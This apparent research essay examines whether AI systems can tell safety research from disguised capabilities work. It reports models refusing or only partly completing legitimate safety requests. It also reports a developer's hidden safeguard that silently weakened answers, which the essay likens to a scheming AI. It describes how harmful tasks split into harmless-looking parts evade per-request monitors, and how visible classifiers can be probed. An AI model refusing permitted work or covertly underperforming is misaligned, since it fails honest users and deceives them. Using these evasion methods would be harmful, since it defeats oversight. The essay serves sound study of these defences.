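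Stating a purpose can also cause a model to refuse. The 2025 blog post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes this happening during work on a set of harmless test questions. The author took 100 items with background text from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and asked four models to rewrite each item as a safe request of the same length and technical level. The author ran the whole set three times with fixed settings. Adding the words "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave poorer or incomplete answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

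This is a cleaner comparison than AISI's because the task stayed the same, but it is small and used models that are now old. Every item contained harmful material, and the phrase might have made no difference if added to a harmless one. It is also unclear whether mentioning safety research in particular caused the effect, since some other stated purpose might have had the same effect.

After AISI reported the refusals, Anthropic reproduced them with its own test, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Each item was a single programming request in which a user asked for help with safety research and described their background and the larger project. The Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of these requests. Anthropic's investigation suggested that the models were overreacting to language common in attempts at misuse, such as when a user justifies a request before anyone has asked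 or gives excessive context about why it is legitimate. Measurements of the models' internal activity supported this explanation, showing that Opus 4.6 represented some of the legitimate requests as harmful or manipulative and then refused them.

This puts honest researchers in an awkward position, because a restriction based on purpose requires them to explain what their work is for, and these models sometimes treated the explanation as suspicious. The explanation is also the easiest part of a request for a dishonest person to fake. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of tasks whose stated aim is to make AI more capable, and 5% of tasks whose stated aim is safety. Its detection rate is 80% when people state their aims truthfully. If it relies on the stated aim alone, it will refuse only 5% of capabilities tasks disguised as safety research, the same share as of honest safety tasks.

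### Fewer refusals in later models

Newer Claude models refuse much less. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of the requests in Anthropic's test. In April 2026 AISI published a larger study. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* used 297 scenarios in which the assistant always worked alone. Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused almost none of them. In the accompanying paper, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that all the models sometimes completed only part of a task.

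Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a further round of AISI tests on Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 never refused outright, but it partly refused in 7.2% of cases. Partial refusal rates for earlier models were 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. A model that almost never refuses outright, as was true of Opus 4.7 in April, can therefore still leave a fair amount of work unfinished. This is a problem for anyone who relies on refusals as a safeguard, because a model that partly refuses a disguised task may still have completed the useful part.

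The same system card gives results from Anthropic's own refusal test, which again used single programming requests with a clear application to AI safety. Mythos 5 had the lowest refusal rate of any model Anthropic had tested. Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, including a request classifier for frontier model development, had only a slightly higher rate. The safeguards therefore seem to have added few refusals for honest safety researchers, at least on requests that were easy to recognise as safety work.

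It is unclear whether AISI has repeated its test since. AISI had announced no further round on its blog by 26 October 2026, but it did not announce the Mythos 5 round there either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* suggests that AISI did not get to examine the next Mythos model, released in September.

The decline in refusals is good for safety researchers, but it reveals much less about how models handle disguised tasks. A model that understands the research well enough to see that it is harmless would refuse almost nothing on these tests. So would a model that helps with anything described as safety research, because every request in the tests was honest. The limit on detection also applies here, because a model that never refuses an honest safety task can catch only disguised tasks that no honest researcher would send.

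### What refusal training can learn

The Claude models in these studies had learned to refuse harmful requests in general, and as a result they also refused some safety research. A developer could instead train a model specifically to refuse capabilities research. How well that would work depends on who labels the training examples and what they know.

Labellers usually see only the request, so they will mark an obvious capabilities project as something to refuse and a well-disguised one as something to help with, because it looks like safety research. Training on those labels teaches the model to help with well-disguised capabilities projects. Attempts to reduce excessive refusals could make this worse. If the developer adds many examples of safety research that the model should have helped with, and all of them are described truthfully, the model has no reason to learn that a project described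 as safety research might not be.

The developer could avoid this by commissioning disguised tasks and labelling them according to their real purpose. Let π be the share of all tasks that are disguised, and let H(x) and D(x) again be the probabilities of the text x among honest and disguised tasks. With unlimited examples in realistic proportions, the best estimate a model could learn of the chance that x is disguised is

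p(x) = πD(x) / [πD(x) + (1 − π)H(x)].

When the disguise is perfect, D(x) equals H(x), so the estimate is π whatever the text contains. With 1,000 disguised tasks among 11,000, π is about 9%. Refusing such a request makes sense only if helping with a disguised task does more than ten times as much harm as turning away an honest researcher. Training can get a model to apply this trade-off consistently, but it can't make the estimate for an individual request any more certain.

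When the disguise is imperfect, a capable assistant has advantages over a simple classifier. It may know the research literature well enough to notice that an experiment doesn't fit its stated purpose, as when someone claims to be repairing a monitor but measures only general ability. It can also ask questions, see the code and results as the work goes on, and stop halfway. None of the studies measured whether models use these advantages. The early Opus 4.5 reconsidered some refusals when it had room to reason, but it was deciding whether honestly described research was acceptable, which calls for different judgement from deciding whether someone is lying.

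### An experiment that nobody has reported

Neither AISI nor Anthropic tested whether a model trained to refuse capabilities research would recognise a disguised task. The blog post did not test this either, as its models had no such training and its task involved no capabilities research.

The missing experiment would start with finished research projects whose results are known. Experts who had seen those results would sort the projects into safety and capabilities research, then pair projects across the two groups by method, for example matching one interpretability study with another. Unpublished projects would be best, since a model's training data may include the results of published ones. The model would then receive each task with a true description of its purpose, a false one, or none.

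| | True description | No description | False description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Does the training work at all? | Does the model recognise the work by itself? | Detection rate |
| Safety research | False positive rate | How much honest work looks suspicious by itself? | Does the label alone cause refusals? |

A model that based its refusals on the work itself would refuse every task in the top row and help with every task in the bottom row. A model that based them on the label would refuse capabilities research only when it was labelled as such, and would also refuse safety research labelled as capabilities research. Most models would probably fall somewhere between, and the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate would show how much protection the refusals gave. A copy of the model without this training should do the same tasks, to show which refusals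 came from the training.

The people who write the false descriptions should not have trained the model, or the test would partly measure whether the model recognises its trainers' style. The writers should also keep their descriptions private, because a published list of the successful ones would help anyone trying to deceive the assistant. AISI's simulated lab would suit the rest of the experiment well, since the model could work through a whole task there and refuse at any point. The testers would have to record how much of the task it had finished before it stopped.

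Such a test would need many tasks if the effect is small. The testers would need about 430 in each group to distinguish a detection rate of 10% from a false positive rate of 5% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference). Few organisations outside the large AI companies have that many unpublished projects. Distinguishing 30% from 5% would take fewer than 40 tasks in each group.

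Human researchers should review the same documents. If they also failed to identify the disguised tasks, more refusal training would be unlikely to help, and the developer would do better to collect information from outside the request. If they identified disguised tasks that the model missed, the model could still learn to recognize them.

Even a good result could overstate how well a model detects disguised tasks in real use. When AISI showed Mythos 5 pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, the model identified the copy 84% of the time. A model that suspects a test may examine a request more carefully than usual, which would inflate its detection rate. People who disguise real tasks can also learn from refusals, whereas the false descriptions in an experiment stay fixed.

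## Anthropic's 2026 restriction on frontier model development requests

Refusal training leaves the decision to the model, which may give too much weight to the requester's stated purpose. A developer can instead use a classifier that detects requests about certain subjects, regardless of the stated reason. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against requests for help in building the most advanced language models. The restriction withheld one kind of AI development help from the general public while leaving most AI research open. Anthropic wasn't trying to make a safety-only research assistant, and the restriction doesn't consider whether a user does safety research. Public anger forced the company to change the design within two days.

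### A safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released the model on 9 June in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, went to everyone else. The launch announcement listed three areas that the safeguards covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a new model on an existing model's answers). When a classifier detected a request in one of these areas, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and the user would be notified.

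A fourth area appeared only in the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, quotes the passage in full. The passage concerned requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" and gave three examples: pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares huge amounts of text and runs the first and largest stage of a model's training on it), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads one training run over many chips), and accelerator design (the design of the chips themselves).

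Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of handing them over to another model, but it would answer less effectively than it could have, and without showing a notice. Anthropic named three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a pattern of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters, which the developer can apply only when a request calls for them. Anthropic expected the safeguards to have little effect on anything except the model's usefulness for building frontier models. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

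A rate of 0.03% is about 300 requests in every million. That average is a poor guide to the effect on people who work on machine learning, because most requests to Claude have nothing to do with the subject. If one request in a hundred comes from machine learning research, and all the affected requests are among those, the safeguards affect 3% of machine learning research requests, and a larger share for a team that studies training.

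### The reversal

The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to the passage on 10 June, under the heading *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. By then many people in AI were complaining. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, although they could frustrate users, but he considered the hidden one harmful.

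Anthropic gave way the same day. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company also apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

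On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card. The new text keeps the three examples and describes classifiers that "narrowly target" frontier model development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. In Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model answers flagged requests, and the user is told which model answered. Through the main programming interface, flagged requests are refused by default, with a stated category, but customers can arrange for another model to answer instead.

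The revised passage contains no traffic estimate. The old figure of 0.03% was for the hidden safeguards, so it does not apply to classifiers that Anthropic designed to be broader. The launch figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no handover to Opus does not apply either, because Anthropic published it before requests about model development caused handovers.

### Why a visible safeguard flags more honest work

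Anthropic explained in a message to developers why it had originally chosen hidden safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote, and making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards could cover less, so the company could release the model quickly with very few false positives. In the revised system card, Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage first and would work on precision later. It did not say how many more honest requests the broader classifiers would flag.

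If the classifier visibly flags requests, a persistent user can learn from many flags roughly where the boundary lies. According to the essay on the silent safeguards, AISI had already published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that relied on this kind of feedback. When a hidden safeguard takes effect, the user sees only a somewhat worse answer, which could have many causes.

Suppose a classifier scores every request, the scores of honest requests follow a bell curve, and the classifier flags any score more than three standard deviations above their average. It then flags about 0.13% of honest requests. If persistent users can use feedback to lower a forbidden request's score by one standard deviation, the developer has to lower the threshold by the same amount to keep catching them. The classifier then flags about 2.3% of honest requests, roughly seventeen times as many. The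 figures are invented, but any such safety margin will cause a classifier to flag more honest requests, and the ones inside the margin will be those that most resemble forbidden work.

One reader of the essay commented that Fable 5 had already handed over to Opus 4.8 while checking some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader would not have noticed the change without the notification. The comment doesn't make clear which classifier responded, but it illustrates an advantage of visible safeguards, because people can report a mistake only if they know about it. The essay credits user complaints with much of the improvement in Anthropic's earlier, overcautious classifiers. It warns that hidden safeguards would lose this source of correction and could also grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing.

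People disagreed about whether hiding the safeguard would have worked against serious opponents. One commenter thought that a Chinese state effort would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals, leaving only ordinary users unaware. Another doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full ability could easily tell that an answer had been weakened. The essay also asked why Anthropic had not hidden its cybersecurity safeguards as well, if hiding safeguards made them harder to defeat.

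According to its developer page *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic now also discourages probing by charging customers for refused requests about frontier model development, even if the model has produced no output. The company says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in categories where, as of September 2026, it measures few false positives. Precision may well have improved over the summer, but Anthropic gives no rates, and a classifier that rarely flags anything will also produce few false positives.

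### Safety researchers who could not tell

The essay's author talked to many friends in safety research in the day after the release. Almost none could tell whether the hidden safeguards covered their research, which made them very reluctant to use Fable 5. Nick Cammarata, who works on interpretability, raised the same worry publicly. According to the essay, nearly everyone in technical safety research relies on AI systems that write code, and much of their work is close to frontier model development, including interpretability and efforts to make models safer during pretraining and later stages of training.

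This was an informal survey of one person's friends. It recorded what they feared, since none of them could know whether the safeguards had affected their work, and their complaint was that they could not know. A narrow definition in the system card could not reassure them, because a classifier may flag work that its definition excludes, and under the first version they would never have found out.

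A hidden loss of quality can also harm research more than a refusal. Researchers who are refused can write the code themselves or use another model. If the assistant quietly gives them weaker help, they may test a new safeguard with faulty code and conclude that the safeguard doesn't work. Anthropic expected its interventions to have no such side effects outside frontier model development, but researchers whose work was close to that boundary could not check.

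The essay compares the hidden safeguard to a scheming AI, one that appears to cooperate while it pursues a different goal, except that here the model's developer would have chosen the goal. Anthropic's own risk assessment, in the same system card, lists undermining research at other large AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm.

### Safety and self-interest

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. First, it was concerned about "accelerating other AI developers" that might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Second, its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a classifier would enforce that rule against the people most willing to break it.

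These reasons would justify restricting different people. The safety concern applies to any careless developer, even one that doesn't compete with Anthropic, while the terms apply to all competitors, including careful ones. Neither reason seems to justify restricting a university group that trains a language model to study its safety, since the group is neither careless nor a commercial rival. But a classifier that sorts requests by subject cannot exempt the group without information about who is asking.

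Anthropic's own wording tends to support the commercial reason. A heading in the revised system card calls the first version "competitive use safeguards", and the developer page defines the category as help with "competing AI models". Understanding AI inferred that the company was mainly worried about rivals, especially Chinese ones. The essay on the silent safeguards described the policy as pulling up the ladder. If Fable 5 speeds up AI development, withholding that help from other companies, academics and open-source developers makes it harder for them to catch up with Anthropic, which continues to use its own models to build better ones.

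Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule in a post that Fortune quoted. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier development, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His rule would at least restrict the company that imposed it.

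Anthropic's self-interest does not make the safety argument wrong, since the same restriction can both slow down a careless developer and protect a market. Its treatment of honest users who need an exception is more revealing. Anthropic has verification programmes that let vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for less restricted access. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* mentions plans to expand access for cyberdefence and biology research, but none for AI research. A safety researcher whose work keeps setting off the classifier can send feedback. If Anthropic's main concern is developers with poor safeguards, it could offer AI safety researchers a similar programme with little downside.

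### Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and other developers

Anthropic's later announcements could give the impression that it had dropped the restriction. The introduction to the September system card for Fable 5.1 mentions safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not for AI development. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) did the same. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, that the two versions differ mainly in their biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

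The restriction is still in place. The help page lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as models that check every request for "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks". Its examples are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and the development of kernels (low-level programs that run on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. The page no longer mentions pretraining pipelines, but it only gives examples, so the classifier may still cover those pipelines. Flagged requests now go to Opus 5.

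Other companies have similar rules in their contracts. OpenAI's terms, for instance, have long prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. But it is unclear whether any other developer enforces its rule with a classifier. Outsiders might not know if one did, since they learned of Anthropic's first version only because the company described it in the system card.

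### What a restriction by subject can catch

The design has an advantage over refusals that depend on the stated purpose. Someone who wants software for training a model on thousands of chips can call the project safety research, but the software does the same thing either way, and a classifier that recognises the subject should still flag it. The check also covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a harmless-looking message doesn't hide the contents of an attached project. Anthropic hasn't published a test of how the classifier responds to false descriptions, so this advantage is an inference from the design.

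The narrow scope also leaves out most of the work by which capabilities research begins. Going by Anthropic's examples, the restriction would have applied to the histories of human feedback, interpretability, robustness and evaluation roughly as follows:

| Research | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Outside: Atari games and simulated robots | Uncertain: adjusting GPT-3 after its pretraining |
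| Induction heads and H3 | Outside: studying existing models and training two-layer ones on recall tests | Possibly inside: pretraining models with up to 2.7 billion parameters |
| AdvProp | Outside: image classifiers | Outside: larger image classifiers |
| SWE-Gym | Outside: collecting graded programming problems | Uncertain: training an existing model on successful attempts |

None of the early work needed help with the restricted subjects. This fits the estimate Scher reports that many algorithmic innovations take little computing power to develop. A team could test such ideas with Fable 5's full help, and a reviewer who relied on this classifier would probably see no sign of this work until the team scaled up a successful idea.

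The restriction probably slows newcomers more than the companies closest to the frontier. Those companies already have training infrastructure and engineers who maintain it, so they can scale up an idea that Fable 5 helped them find. Newcomers have to build the infrastructure first. This weakens a possible defense of the narrow scope, which is that small experiments matter little until someone applies them to a large model, so the restriction rightly applies where work becomes expensive and clearly aims at a more powerful system.

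Even newcomers still get help, from a somewhat weaker model. Handing a request over instead of refusing it makes every mistake cheaper, because an honest researcher loses less and a dishonest one gains less from escaping the classifier. It can also justify flagging more requests, but only under a certain condition. Let p be the probability that a request is disguised, C the harm from giving it full help, and B the benefit of giving full help to an honest one. Suppose that the weaker model still provides a share f of the benefit and a share g of the harm. Handing over is then worthwhile when

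p(1 − g)C > (1 − p)(1 − f)B.

Refusing outright is equivalent to handing the request to a model that keeps none of the benefit and none of the harm. If the weaker model keeps equal shares of both, handing over is worthwhile for exactly the same requests as refusing. If it keeps 90% of the benefit but only 50% of the harm, handing over is worthwhile at one-fifth the odds of disguise that would justify refusing. It is an open question whether Opus is relatively better for safety research than for frontier development, and there is no obvious reason why it should be, since the two fields use the same methods.

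The 0.03% figure was a forecast of the share of traffic the first version would affect, and it did not distinguish honest requests from others. There is no published detection rate for disguised tasks. The system card for Fable 5 has a section on attempts to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards, including external tests by AISI and a bug bounty (a reward for people who find weaknesses), but it has no such section for the restriction on model development.

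Anthropic's statement that the classifier produces few false positives is hard to apply to safety research, because the classifier detects a request's subject. A safety team might ask for help building a pretraining pipeline to test whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes a model safer. If the classifier flags this request, it has identified the subject correctly, and Anthropic might well not count the flag as an error, but it would be a false positive for someone trying to separate safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic's refusal test provides little evidence about such projects, because its requests were easy to recognise as safety work.

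A wider scope would catch more disguised tasks, but the number of honest tasks flagged would rise faster. Suppose again that there are 10,000 honest safety tasks and 1,000 disguised ones, and that training infrastructure and chip design account for 0.1% of the honest tasks and 5% of the disguised ones. A perfect classifier for those subjects flags 10 honest tasks and 50 disguised ones, so most of its flags are correct, but it misses 950 disguised tasks. Now suppose the developer extends the scope to experiments that train small models or examine their internal workings, and that these account for another 40% of the honest tasks and 60% of the disguised ones. The classifier now flags 4,010 honest tasks and 650 disguised ones.

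These shares are guesses, but the pattern follows from the overlap between the fields. Few safety projects involve chip design, but many examine or train small models. Within those subjects, the classifier has no other way to tell honest tasks from disguised ones. Sending everything it flags to a weaker model would disadvantage two fifths of safety research, and 350 of the 1,000 disguised tasks would still receive full help.

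## Judging a series of requests together: experiments on split misuse

A classifier that sorts requests by subject can miss a project split into separate tasks, because each task may concern a subject the classifier allows. Someone who read all the tasks together might still recognise the project's purpose. Series-level monitoring tries to automate this by judging a sequence of requests together. Researchers have developed it mainly to catch fraud, cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Apart from one study of model copying, they have not tested it on anything close to capabilities research.

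Several experiments have shown that splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts weakens checks that judge each request separately. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) measured this effect with DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI systems that work with company software such as databases and code repositories. Six of the seven models tested refused between 88% and 96% of the tasks when shown the whole task. When shown one part at a time, the same models refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of the tasks. Three separate classifiers, also shown single parts, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. DecompBench shows that most of the evidence a monitor needs is visible only when the parts are seen together, though it doesn't test a defence.

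### Reading the whole conversation

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a simple monitor, a small language model with carefully written instructions. Whenever a new request arrives, the monitor reads it together with the earlier ones and judges whether the series is heading towards something harmful. The team collected 4,634 tasks, including questions, image requests and jobs for AI agents, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts.

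The monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for recognising harmful content, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks and used another model to search for weaknesses. They concluded that guarding against split tasks is "surprisingly easy".

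That success rate covers only harmful series, so it doesn't show how many honest ones the monitor would stop. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested the same design on 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones from Chen's collection. Their version scored each message for suspicion from 1 to 10, and they set the threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the harmless series. It then caught 95.6% of the harmful ones. A monitor that saw only the assistant's latest message, without the history, caught 78.4%.

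But the sequential monitor usually flagged harmful series too early. For each series, Pramod and colleagues marked a window from the assistant's first harmful step to the step that achieved the goal. At best, the monitor's first flag fell inside this window in 17% of harmful series. A version that judged the assistant's latest action in the context of the conversation reached 43%, and the best design they tried reached about 50%. Many of the early flags came at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Chen's original scoring doesn't penalise early flags, because it gives credit for any flag up to the harmful step.

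Early flags would be a bigger problem in AI research, since safety and capabilities projects often begin with the same experiments. A monitor that flags the preparation will stop both. Some evidence also suggests that these monitors flag a series because of its subject. On most of the models Pramod and colleagues tried, the monitor versions that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of series in which the assistant had refused at the first harmful step.

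### Keeping the most suspicious requests

A research project can last for months and run through hundreds of conversations, too many for a small model to reread at every request. A stateful defence keeps a selective record instead. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such defences, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. The researchers started with 4,800 generated questions and kept only those that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without safeguards could answer. This left fifty biology questions and some on cybersecurity. For comparison, they used questions that models answer without refusing, taken from an existing test of dangerous knowledge, so that the monitor could not succeed just by recognising the field.

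Misuse was hard to detect from single requests. The researchers measured detection by the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. An earlier version of Llama Guard scored 0.60 on parts of split tasks, and 0.76 after they trained it on examples from the benchmark.

Their defence scores each of a user's requests and saves up to 30 of the most suspicious. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the saved list and judges the user as a whole. In tests on histories of 10 to 400 requests, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86 for a large model, Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the small trained one. Reading the saved list worked better than reading the last few dozen requests, because the list kept older evidence. False positives still rose sharply when harmful requests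 made up only a small part of a user's history.

The list can contain only requests that the first score picks out. This works tolerably for a dangerous biology project if its parts look slightly suspicious. But a split capabilities project may consist of requests that any safety team would make, such as training a small model or plotting its errors, and these would not rank above the user's other work. If the developer made the score sensitive to such requests, they would also fill the lists of honest safety researchers.

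### Honest people who want the same pieces

Both designs assume that the monitor knows which requests come from the same user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that drops this assumption and groups requests by content instead. An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then groups the request with earlier ones that have a similar meaning, whichever accounts they came from. If a group collects enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious parts and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

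In a simulation with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of cyberattacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% while refusing a similar share of harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 66% of attacks and refused 1.5% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor caught 55% of attacks. The system relies on the parts of an attack resembling one another. In AI research, the requests of unrelated teams also resemble one another, so a group of similar requests might come from one split project or from twenty honest teams studying the same kind of model.

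Research on model copying shows how serious this confusion can be. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models with the answers. This is capabilities research, yet the accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a company could detect such a campaign from the requests alone. Each week, Khilar's monitor searches real chat records for a group of accounts whose requests jointly differ from recent traffic. On 17 weeks of data held back for a final test, its three main versions caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

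Khilar also simulated an honest customer who used ten accounts to test a model on school mathematics problems. The three versions of the monitor raised the alarm in 87% to 100% of weeks, almost exactly as often as for copying, so they could not tell an honest evaluation from an attempt to build a stronger rival. The copying accounts in these tests also made up a large share of the traffic. Where their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

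A short proof explains the confusion. Suppose that, in a share π of weeks, an honest group appears whose requests follow the same distribution as the campaign's. The monitor must flag that group as often as it flags the campaign. If the company tolerates false alarms in at most a share α of honest weeks, then

detection rate ≤ α/π.

If such a group appears in one week in five and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Detection is therefore limited even when the monitor reads a whole series of tasks, as it is when the monitor reads the text of only one.

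Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found a similar limit for split tasks. They assembled 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of software. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Under this rule, the best practical monitor in their main test let 97.6% of the harmful tasks through. A monitor given perfect information about what every request would provide stopped all the harmful tasks, but only by refusing 22% of the honest requests for the same pieces. A hypothetical monitor that also had information about who would combine the answers could have stopped all the harmful tasks without refusing any honest users.

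If the monitor cannot tell the disguised request for a piece from the honest ones, the number of honest requests determines how many it must refuse to stop the project. Let d be the number of honest requests per disguised request, for the necessary piece where that ratio is lowest. To stop the project with probability r, the monitor must refuse at least rd honest requests on average. If d is 20, even a 50% chance of stopping the project requires refusing at least ten honest requests on average. In AI research d would probably be large, since safety teams routinely do the same tasks that make up a capabilities project.

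### Harmful goals and disputed ones

Misuse in the three benchmarks is also easier for a monitor to spot than it would be in AI research, because the goals include theft, fraud and blackmail, which almost everyone recognises as harmful once the parts are put together. DecompBench checks success mainly with fixed rules about the final state of the computer system, such as whether a particular row has appeared in a database. Nobody could write an equivalent rule for capabilities research, because safety and capabilities projects both end with code, a trained model and a chart of its scores.

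For instance, the monitoring team and the contract company that wanted the same study of long inputs could send the same series of requests. If each then applied the findings without the assistant, the series would contain no harmful final step for a monitor to catch.

Unlike a single plan, a series of requests shows how a team reacts to its results. Suppose a team says it is making an image model harder to fool, and it measures both robustness and ordinary accuracy, as an honest team would. Over thirty experiments, it abandons every change that improves robustness alone and develops every change that improves accuracy. By then, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt the team's description, though no single experiment would have justified that doubt. None of these studies tested whether a monitor can notice such a pattern. Some honest researchers would also show it, because they came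 across an unexpected capability gain and followed it up.

Experiments on split misuse should use records of real safety projects as the honest cases. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) compared a detector's results on artificial harmless conversations, about subjects such as cooking and travel, with its results on real chat traffic. The artificial ones made the detector look better than it was. Artificial safety projects would probably have the same effect, since a model asked to write one is likely to produce a tidy textbook example.

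### Records that someone would have to share

A monitor can judge a series of requests together only if it has access to all of them. A team may have several accounts, use different companies' models for different parts of its work, and run an open model on its own computers. Many honest teams do all three to save money or for convenience. Each company then sees only some of the requests, and no outsider sees what the local model did. Kothamasu and colleagues make the same objection to defences that keep a record for each user.

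To reassemble the series, a reviewer would need to know which accounts belong to the same organisation, what each requested and when, and preferably what the experiments found. Companies already combine some such records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, Anthropic identified the copying campaigns from internet addresses, technical data about the requests, infrastructure, and reports from other companies. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that Anthropic shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. But Anthropic shares this intelligence after finding an operation, and to discover a split research project, companies would have to share records routinely, before anyone was under suspicion. For work on local models, the reviewer would need the organisation's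 own code history and computing logs.

The loss of privacy would be large. The records would reveal unpublished ideas, failed experiments and sometimes confidential data, and the companies receiving them would often compete with the people who wrote them. A safety team that studies the weaknesses of one company's model might not want that company to read its plans. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and Khilar warns that pooling everyone's requests can create new ways for private information to leak. An independent body could hold the records instead, which would keep them from competitors, but a thief could then steal them all from one place.

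Better records would also help some users more than others. Sun and colleagues calculated what an ideal monitor would have to refuse if each requester made only one attempt. To stop every harmful task, it had to refuse about 0.8% of the honest requests for the same pieces when those requests came from stable, recognisable groups, and 17.5% when honest users were as unfamiliar as the dishonest one. The advantage of having recognisable groups largely disappeared once a refused requester could try again. If a monitor relied on familiarity, most of its mistaken refusals would also fall on newcomers, such as students and small laboratories.

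### One disguised series in a thousand

Companies could protect privacy better by sharing only the series that a monitor has already flagged. Whether that is a real protection depends on how many of the flags are right. Suppose a monitor examines a million series, of which 0.1% are disguised capabilities projects. It detects 93% of the disguised series and flags 5% of the honest ones. There are 1,000 disguised series and 999,000 honest ones, so it flags

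0.93 × 1,000 = 930 disguised series, and
0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950 honest series.

Only 930 of the 50,880 flags (about 1.8%) are correct, so the companies would be sharing the research records of more than fifty honest teams for every dishonest one. Refusing requests based on the flag alone would be just as unfair.

The 0.1% is a guess, but the other two figures are realistic for misuse that is easier to define. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a model's internal activity. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages in cybersecurity work at a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, whereas a language model that read the text detected 72.7%. In the October test, the sequential monitor had a detection rate of 95.6% and a false positive rate of up to 10%. At a 10% false positive rate, fewer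 than 1% of its flags would be correct.

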